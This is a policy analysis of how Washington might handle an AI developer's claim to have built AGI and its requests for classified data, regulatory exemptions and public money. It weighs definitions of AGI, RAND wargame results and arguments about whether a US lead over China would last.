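# What a government can do when an AI company says it has built general-purpose AI and asks for classified data, legal exemptions or federal money

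## The claim, the requests and the officials who would decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. No regulator certifies it and there is no agreed test for it, yet companies have begun to announce it. A company that does so may also ask its government for classified data, exemption from laws that bind its competitors, public money or protection from losses. Such treatment is special status if other companies do not get it, and a government has to decide whether to grant it, on what evidence and in return for what. Most of the leading private AI developers are American, so Washington would face this decision first. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has already rehearsed a version of it in an exercise.

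The idea of AGI had a military side early on. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud wrote of systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, according to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But the term became popular around the turn of the century because researchers felt that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

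### The announcements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

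It is hard to tell which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports his remark alongside OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman based his claim mainly on Astra's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would, and he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). According to an account quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He was referring to an earlier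 agreement with Microsoft, which at one stage provided for an expert panel to verify such a claim.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he did not mention the test he had given on a podcast in March, which defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. On a recent earnings call he had also called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot (2026).

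Both men had something to gain. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Huang's post said that Astra had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. These interests do not make the claim false, but because of them the announcement adds little to what the test results already show.

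The test results were strong but narrower than the claim. Brockman had emphasized ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Astra scored 99.9% on it inside OpenAI's own harness, the software and tools that surround a model during a test. In the standard harness, The Next Web reported a score of 62.7% and Forlini reported 66%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of human intelligence, and he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

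OpenAI's leaders did not all agree. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he said it was close or more or less here. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, published an essay on the day of Huang's post that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

### Three definitions applied to Astra

Astra has a respectable but unproven case under the charter's definition, which is based on economic work. OpenAI says that the model can lay out a printed circuit board, draft a tax return and handle financial modelling with little oversight. But the charter's threshold is *most* economically valuable work, and a list of tasks does not establish a majority. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also notes that the evidence omits one of OpenAI's own economic-work benchmarks. The result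 also depends on which work is counted. The charter makes no exception for manual labour, whereas METR counts only non-physical work but requires expert quality and projects that last months. Johnson objects that wages, regulation and institutions determine which work is valuable, so the threshold moves with the labour market.

Some people measure economic results instead, such as 10% annual growth in the world economy. Investors do not seem to expect growth close to that. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that growth on the scale AI executives describe would come with real interest rates (rates after inflation) near 10%, and that Astra's release hardly moved real rates.

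A second group of definitions is based on the breadth of human abilities. Roytburg cites a well-known version, which requires AGI to match or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a list of ten feats, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Breadth is a demanding standard because one ordinary gap can defeat the claim, however spectacular the results elsewhere. Halperin said flatly that Astra does not meet it. But his own trial is weak evidence about Astra because he used an earlier model, GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of supervision to move his music playlists from one service to another.

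In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a third approach, replacing the single threshold with five levels of performance: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging AGI performs as well as or slightly better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a Superhuman one outperforms every skilled person. They already placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level. Astra, a far stronger system, must therefore count as AGI, and the only dispute is over its level. Their paper does not settle that dispute, because it does not specify the tasks, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human performance used for comparison.

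Depending on the definition, the same model is thus unproven, not AGI, or AGI at some unknown level, even if everyone agrees on its test scores. If an official made access to classified data depend on whether a model counts as AGI, the company requesting access would have a strong incentive to choose the definition that is easiest to meet.

### What a developer would ask for

A developer has reasons to want special status whatever its system is called. Classified information can help with testing, since a company cannot easily tell whether its model reveals weapons secrets without knowing what they are. It can also help with security, since intelligence agencies may know which foreign services are trying to steal from the company. A model trained on classified data could do work that only the government buys. Exemptions from rules save time and reduce legal risk. Public money, or a promise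 of it, lowers the cost of building data centres. A loan guarantee, for instance, commits the government to repay the lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender will accept a lower interest rate.

OpenAI made all of these requests in a fifteen-page proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan, submitted in March 2025 by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) based the case for help on a race between an American industry that was approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He did not claim that OpenAI had already built AGI.

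Lehane asked for more limited access to secrets than the phrase "access to classified data" suggests. He asked the government to give American AI companies classified threat intelligence to help them reduce the risks their models add in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend themselves against espionage. He also urged agencies to work with industry on custom models "trained on classified datasets" for jobs with no commercial market, such as analysing satellite imagery or classified nuclear tasks. He expected that the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) would probably have to be kept on the agencies' own premises. He did not ask to train OpenAI's commercial products on classified data. He also asked the government to speed up facility clearances for leading labs "committed to supporting national security". A facility clearance is the government's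 finding that a company, and not only its staff, may hold classified information, and Lehane wrote that getting one can take a year or longer.

The document's first request concerned state law. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and proposed a voluntary arrangement. Companies that kept the federal government informed about risks and new capabilities would receive liability protections, including pre-emption (displacement by federal law) of state rules on the security of advanced models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed the year before. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress", so it knew that the White House could not grant this request alone.

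He also suggested lighter federal rules, including a temporary waiver of FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services. He said approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three under commercial standards. Vendors would still have to meet FedRAMP's continuous monitoring requirements while they waited. He proposed exclusions from federal environmental review for AI infrastructure too, possibly through a national security waiver.

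Lehane backed government guarantees, loans, tax credits and advance commitments to buy computing power some months before OpenAI's talk of a federal backstop drew wider attention. He also wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put defence orders first, to prioritise turbines and transformers for data centres. The government can use the same law to direct a company.

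Lehane framed nearly all of this as policy for a class of companies, "of all sizes" in the case of state law, rather than as favours to OpenAI. In practice, some of it would reach only a few companies, since one of his suggested criteria for faster FedRAMP approval was a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. Part of the agenda has since gone ahead without any finding about AGI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

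### Who would decide in Washington

No single official could approve all of a company's requests for classified data, legal exemptions and federal money. Different bodies hold those powers, and several of them have no authority over the others.

| Body | What it could grant, refuse or settle |
|---|---|
| National Security Council | Coordinates the departments and prepares the president's decision; cannot appropriate money or change a statute |
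| Pentagon | Defence contracts, its classified networks, clearances for its contractors |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Classified tests of a model's cyber abilities |
| Energy Department | Nuclear secrets, the national laboratories, loans for energy projects |
| Commerce Department | Model testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); export controls |
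| Congress | Pre-emption of state law, appropriations, limits on liability |
| Courts | Whether an agency had the power it used; copyright and other private claims |

President Trump added another body in October 2026, a task force that he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority or budget, and that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while he helps to coordinate with them. The task force can still get commitments from AI companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model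 safety'*, reports that they agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The task force's name could cause some confusion, because a September order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A developer that claimed to have built superintelligence would therefore be using the government's ordinary term for any AI.

The closest thing to an official verdict on a model is a designation by the NSA. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a secret benchmark of cyber abilities and lets the agency's director designate a model that passes a threshold as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order bars reading this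 arrangement as a licensing requirement. Because the designation depends only on cyber abilities, a narrow system could receive it while a broad one with mediocre cyber skills might not. Brockman reported that officials had looked at Astra and asked for no changes, but their review could not approve or reject the model.

The Energy Department would matter most if the developer wanted nuclear data or the use of federal laboratories. Lehane said that by early 2025 OpenAI had brought 1,500 scientists together with those laboratories to try its tools. The Genesis Mission, a later federal programme, joins the laboratories with private industry more broadly, according to New India Abroad's *Trump launches 'genesis mission' to drive AI-led US innovation*. The courts would become involved last, when a state, a competitor or a copyright holder sued over what the other officials had granted.

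### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has explicitly told one group of officials to prepare for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, chaired by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess rivals' pursuit of AGI and ways to defend against it, and work out how commanders could remain able to override such systems.

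The act does not define AGI. A bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have put the term in the committee's name, but Congress chose a vaguer title. The committee's members will have to define AGI themselves or write a policy without a definition. Congress asked them for policy on the Pentagon's own use of AI and on foreign threats, so their mandate does not cover a developer's requests for exemptions or money.

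The committee has not yet reported its findings, which are due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee had been set up or had met, although the law did not require the Pentagon to announce either. They also note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required only quarterly meetings, so it might meet three or four times before the deadline. A developer that made its claim before then would find no published Pentagon policy on AGI from the committee.

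People disagree about whether the government should back the developer to secure a lead over rivals, give it no special status, take public control of the work, or set conditions first and perhaps slow the work down. Supporters of these four positions differ on five questions: whether anyone can check the claim, whether the government can share secrets safely, which laws the executive can waive, what public money buys, and how far the state can compel the company.

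## The case for backing the developer: how much a lead over rivals is worth

Supporters of special status argue that if a Chinese laboratory is only months behind, and if the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, then delay in Washington could do far more harm than a wasteful contract. To accept this argument, officials must believe that a lead is valuable and that federal help would lengthen it, but they need not trust the company or believe everything it says about its system.

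China does seem to be close. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer "near-frontier performance" and that American businesses already use them widely. A week later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that, in his pessimistic case for China, export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors.

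### Two proposals for public backing

The best-known call for a national effort came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

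Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the two specific measures relied on private companies rather than a government laboratory. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for defence orders, so that suppliers fill those orders first. Federal purchasing had already sped up a private industry when Operation Warp Speed bought Covid-19 vaccines in advance.

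A developer that cited the commission today would face two difficulties. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is far more than Brockman claimed for GPT-6 Astra. The commission also wanted to pay for reaching AGI, so a company that says it has already built it needs to argue instead that public support would keep the country ahead. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist's post written on the day the report came out, objected that the commission was urging a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

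Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed another kind of public backing, a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together at facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reasoned that if the trend in costs continued, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which only the richest companies and states could afford. The partners would agree on and run a pilot project, then increase their investment only as the pilot justified it. Later they would bring in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

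Belfield argued that such a partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than a project led by one state or by the big technology companies. He did not propose it as a way to win a race. It would sit alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and limits on who may import advanced chips, and he expected these institutions to take years or decades to build. The developer would gain capital, chips and protection, but it might have to give up its independent programme when the partners absorbed the remaining projects. Belfield acknowledged that the case for the partnership would weaken if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms made huge runs unnecessary.

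### What a government could speed up

The government controls some of the things that hold a developer back, and electricity is the clearest example. SCSP (2025), an American think tank concerned with technology competition, judged that the United States was ahead in chips, top-tier data centres and cloud services, while China had superior energy capacity. A company can buy turbines, but it cannot issue itself a permit or move itself up the queue for a grid connection. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends better federal planning and permitting, faster connection to the grid, technology that carries more power over existing lines, and extra generation in emergencies. RAND estimates that such reforms together could materially expand the power available to data centres by 2030.

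The argument about data is weaker than it first appears, because American intelligence archives hold little of the industrial data that China is collecting. In August 2026 the USCC reported that leading American AI companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically gathering data from businesses and the physical world that web crawlers can't reach, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The commission's example was China's factories and industrial robots, which produce data for training other robots. Satellite images and nuclear records could help a developer build special models for the agencies that own them, as Lehane proposed, but they would not close a gap in manufacturing data. The commission's vice chairman, Michael Kuiken, asked Congress for a national data strategy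 and called it the most important recommendation. A chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also covers China's use of data.

Protection from spies is the most useful help the government can give that a developer cannot buy. Theft of the developer's model would wipe out the lead that the government's other support had helped to build. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He expected that companies would need help from their country's intelligence services to reach the top levels, which are meant to withstand a foreign state. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses told a House committee in June 2026 that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing,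 though others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

By Lehane's figures, the ordinary wait for a facility clearance or for a cloud service's security approval could be longer than a nine-month lead. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) write that officials foresaw many of the forces behind past crises but failed to plan for the worst forms they took. Chorev and Predd expect some AI measures that seem unnecessary now to look urgent and obvious in hindsight.

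But a lead of only months weakens the case for some of the developer's requests. The government could provide threat intelligence and a quicker clearance before such a lead ended. Power reforms that bring results by 2030 would come too late for that, so they make sense only if the contest is still undecided at the end of the decade. These reforms would also help every American developer, so the government could carry them out without giving any one company special status.

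### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has put almost exactly this decision to groups of officials and analysts. Its Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, after a crisis involving advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

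*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another scenario in the series, describes the method the exercises share. Ten to 16 people take part, without preparation, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of an office but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, the players discuss objectives and options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and they recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world whose politics and technology are otherwise much like today's.

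*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and asked for "direct U.S. government support". RAND published the report in October 2025, less than eleven months before Brockman's announcement.

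Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Their list closely resembled the one OpenAI had sent to the White House that March. But they also wanted the government to have its own understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and a framework for dealing with the companies before a crisis. They knew they were being asked to accept two technical claims, the company's explicit one and the assumption behind China's 12-month schedule that AGI was so near.

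The players disagreed about what being first to AGI would mean. Those who thought it would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual processes. This belief also affected how seriously players considered options that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI development or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

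Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a development gave a lasting first-mover advantage and what its long-term benefits would be.

The exercise is useful evidence about how such a decision gets made. People with the same briefing made different recommendations because they disagreed about one fact, whether a lead would last, so the government would benefit from studying that question in advance. The exercise can't settle the question, because the players had no way to find out the answer. Even if they had all believed a lead would last, their agreement would have proved nothing about China.

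The six sessions also do not show what a real Principals Committee would do. Nobody had to find the money, persuade Congress or defend a waiver in court. The order of events may have influenced the players, because hearing about a Chinese crash programme before the American company's request makes the request look urgent. Runs without the Chinese programme would show how much of the support depended on it. The players may also differ from the people who would decide. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, which used a scenario about rogue AI agents, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the others were analysts. RAND intends to analyse many more runs before judging which policies are best.

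### How a lead could last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out the stakes in a simple model. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting AGI after its rival has built it. In the model, countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste.

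In a simplified version of the model, suppose that accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by *p* and adds an expected cost *c*. Accelerating is then worthwhile only if *p*(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If winning is worth 100 (*A*) and coming second is worth 40 (*B*), a 10-percentage-point better chance of winning is worth 6. If the loser can copy most of what the winner has, so that *B* rises to 90, the same improvement is worth only 1. AGI could therefore be enormously valuable and still not justify a race, because the benefit of racing depends on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. The model does not estimate that difference. It also assumes that exactly one country develops AGI, so the values of *A* and *B* have to account for any later catching up.

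The most discussed reason to expect a large difference is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The leader's better systems would do better research, so the rival would fall further behind each month. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes this idea as central to the American debate over technology controls.

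The argument is partly right. Faster research widens the leader's advantage in capability, but it does not lengthen the rival's delay unless the rival lacks something it needs to follow, such as chips. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead when its systems double the speed of its research. In the nine months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace. The rival's research then doubles in speed too. From then on, the leader is twice as far ahead in capability as it was at the start, but the rival still reaches each milestone nine months late. The delay also stays constant under any other acceleration that depends only on how capable a laboratory's systems have become.

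A wider gap for nine months may be enough if the leader can use that time to do something the rival cannot undo. The usual example is a cyberattack. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators to imagine a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model might find and exploit so many weaknesses in an enemy's defences that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike".

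In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyberattacks have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks a shortage of experts has done the most to limit their effects, and that AI could change this mainly by easing that shortage. That makes Mitre's scenario more plausible than the historical record suggests. It also means that officials would learn more about this kind of advantage from the NSA's classified cyber tests than from any general test of AGI.

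Even a very successful strike would probably leave the most important weapons intact. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver its weapons by other means. A state with AGI might have a far stronger economy and army than its rival and still be unable to invade it safely. On this view, the first mover might gain much influence but could not make a nuclear-armed rival give in.

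### How a lead could fade

Rivals can also close the gap by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it gets some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American companies help supply training data for Chinese ones.

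Supporters and opponents of backing the developer can both use this finding. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models, they may struggle to overtake them, and blocking distillation should lengthen the American lead. But until distillation is blocked, each American advance also gives those laboratories a better model to copy, so public money that strengthened an American model would also speed up its Chinese competitors. A government that wanted a lasting lead would have to make its support conditional on protection against distillation and theft.

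Restricted chips are reaching China too. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military now hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. A rival would need these chips to run its own accelerated research, so the strongest reason to expect the lead to grow depends on export controls that do not fully work. Rhodium Group compares robust enforcement with a more transactional approach to China, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

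Commercial advantages may not go to the leader, since a country in second place can evidently gain a lasting hold on a market. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards and access to new markets among the possible rewards for reaching AGI first. But the House committee's report describes Chinese developers winning American customers with models that are cheap, easy to adapt and close enough to the frontier. It calls the free distribution of these models a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on them. The chairmen compare it with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove.

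China may not be aiming at the same goal. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. There may also be no clear moment when anyone wins. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts and members of Congress who met in January 2026 broadly agreed that the security risks of AI grow as systems gain abilities, and do not depend on one milestone. If the benefits also arrive gradually, a company's announcement that it has reached AGI is weak evidence of how far ahead it is or how long it will stay ahead.

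### Whether a rush provokes the rival

Beijing would notice a large American programme to win the race, and it might respond with one of its own. Abraham and colleagues show how two countries can get stuck in a race because each expects to lose out if it slows down alone, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. Two Moonshots offers a hint of this, since many of its American players wanted to accelerate when they heard of a Chinese programme. Chinese officials who heard of an American one might well do the same.

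They might also try to stop it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Even if AGI could never make a disarming strike possible, the fear that a rival was about to gain that ability could lead a state to attack first. Instead of missiles, it could use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations, which Mueller notes could remain covert and so would be hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

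Sarah Kreps, another contributor, gives the most direct reply. She thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each side is unsure what the other has or intends. If she is right, going slowly might be more dangerous, because a faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and give both sides a shared understanding of the risks.

Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, but special status would tend to produce only speed. Classified data, secret tests and work on closed government networks would make it harder for Beijing to tell what the developer had built. Supporters could instead cite Fearon and argue that China need not panic because its nuclear deterrent would survive. But if AGI cannot overturn the nuclear balance, the United States also has less to fear from coming second.

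In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should respond to this danger by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They want the country to be able to withstand whatever happens, including a rival's breakthrough, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Officials who took this approach would have good reason to help a developer defend itself against sabotage and theft, but much less reason to pay it to go faster.

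### Evidence that a lead would last

Even before AGI is built, officials can learn whether leads in AI last by watching what happens to current ones.

| What to measure | Sign of a lasting lead | Sign of a fading lead |
|---|---|---|
| Months until a rival matches each new American model on tests that neither developer has seen | The delay grows from one model to the next | The delay stays the same or shrinks |
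| Rivals' progress after American companies block distillation | It slows and does not recover | It recovers through the rivals' own research |
| Speed of AI research on each side | The leader accelerates and the rival cannot, for lack of chips | The rival accelerates once it has similar models |
| Weaknesses that a new model finds in important computer systems | Defenders cannot repair them before a rival has a similar model | Defenders repair them within weeks |
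| Attempts to steal model weights | Protected companies keep out foreign states | Spies obtain a leading model |

The delay in months is the most informative of these, but only if officials measure it at the same level of ability each time. A bigger difference in scores could mean only that both sides are improving faster. The present crackdown on distillation should provide an early result. If Chinese models do fall nine months behind and stay there, that will be evidence that copying had kept them close.

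Even that would not justify backing a particular company, because the restrictions on China might have produced the whole effect without any help to an American developer. To justify special status, officials would also need evidence that the help itself adds months to the lead, and that the United States would lose those months if it left the work to the company's American competitors.

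## The case for giving the company no special status

Opponents of special status think officials don't need to settle how long a lead would last. A government can treat the developer like any other software supplier. It can test the product, compare it with rival products, pay for what works and hold the company to the same laws as everyone else. A system that really matches people across most intellectual work should win many of these comparisons without help, and if it falls short, the government has lost only the price of a trial.

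The AGI label also carries no legal rights. Federal law defines artificial intelligence, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, as any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives that people have set. Both a spam filter and GPT-6 Astra meet that definition. The law that created the Pentagon's steering committee mentions AGI but gives developers no entitlement based on the term. Deciding whether a model is AGI does not help an official find out whether it can read satellite images.

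### AI as normal technology

Much of the theory behind this position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

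*AI as Normal Technology* treats inventing AI methods, building products and spreading those products through society as separate stages, which move at different speeds. Narayanan uses programming as his example in slides of the same title for the World Bank. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and software that adapts to each user comes later. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind the technology because institutions and regulation change slowly. High benchmark scores measure progress in methods, so they are a poor guide to economic effects.

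Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a May 2025 follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, a developer that announces AGI has advanced the technology, but most of the economic and military benefit still depends on adoption. A country that used AI widely could then do better than the country that invented it, and competition between suppliers would help adoption by keeping prices down.

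*AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. According to a critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essay also warns that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

The thesis that AI is a normal technology does not depend on models being weak, so Astra's impressive test results do not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call it strange that some readers came round to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan conceded to a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. Supporters of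 backing the developer rely on that same process when they argue that a lead would last. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and a month after Astra's release he was making his case in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it covers the full human range, and sees no reason to expect it to stop short. Covering that range would undermine the forecast of slow adoption in software, where an AI could do much of the work of installing and managing other AIs. It would matter less in medicine or aviation, where a capable system still needs permission to operate. *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects can arrive gradually at first and still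 be unlike anything before them. But it accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because avoiding delays to defensive work matters more if the technology is abnormal.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further than Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which traces the debate about AGI to 1990s science fiction and calls it a scandal that the dream still shapes policy discussion. But an idea's origin is weak evidence against it, and officials would do better to rely on the argument about adoption.

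A developer could not use the argument that AI is a normal technology to escape existing law, because a company that makes a normal technology should obey the same rules as other companies. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### What favouring one company does to the others

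If the government gave quick clearances and cheap loans to the first company to announce AGI, other companies would have a reason to make the same announcement. A careful company that published its system's failures would be at a disadvantage to one that made bolder claims. Cheaper loans and earlier information about threats could also let the favoured company undercut competitors with equally good models. The government might then have fewer companies to choose from at its next round of purchasing.

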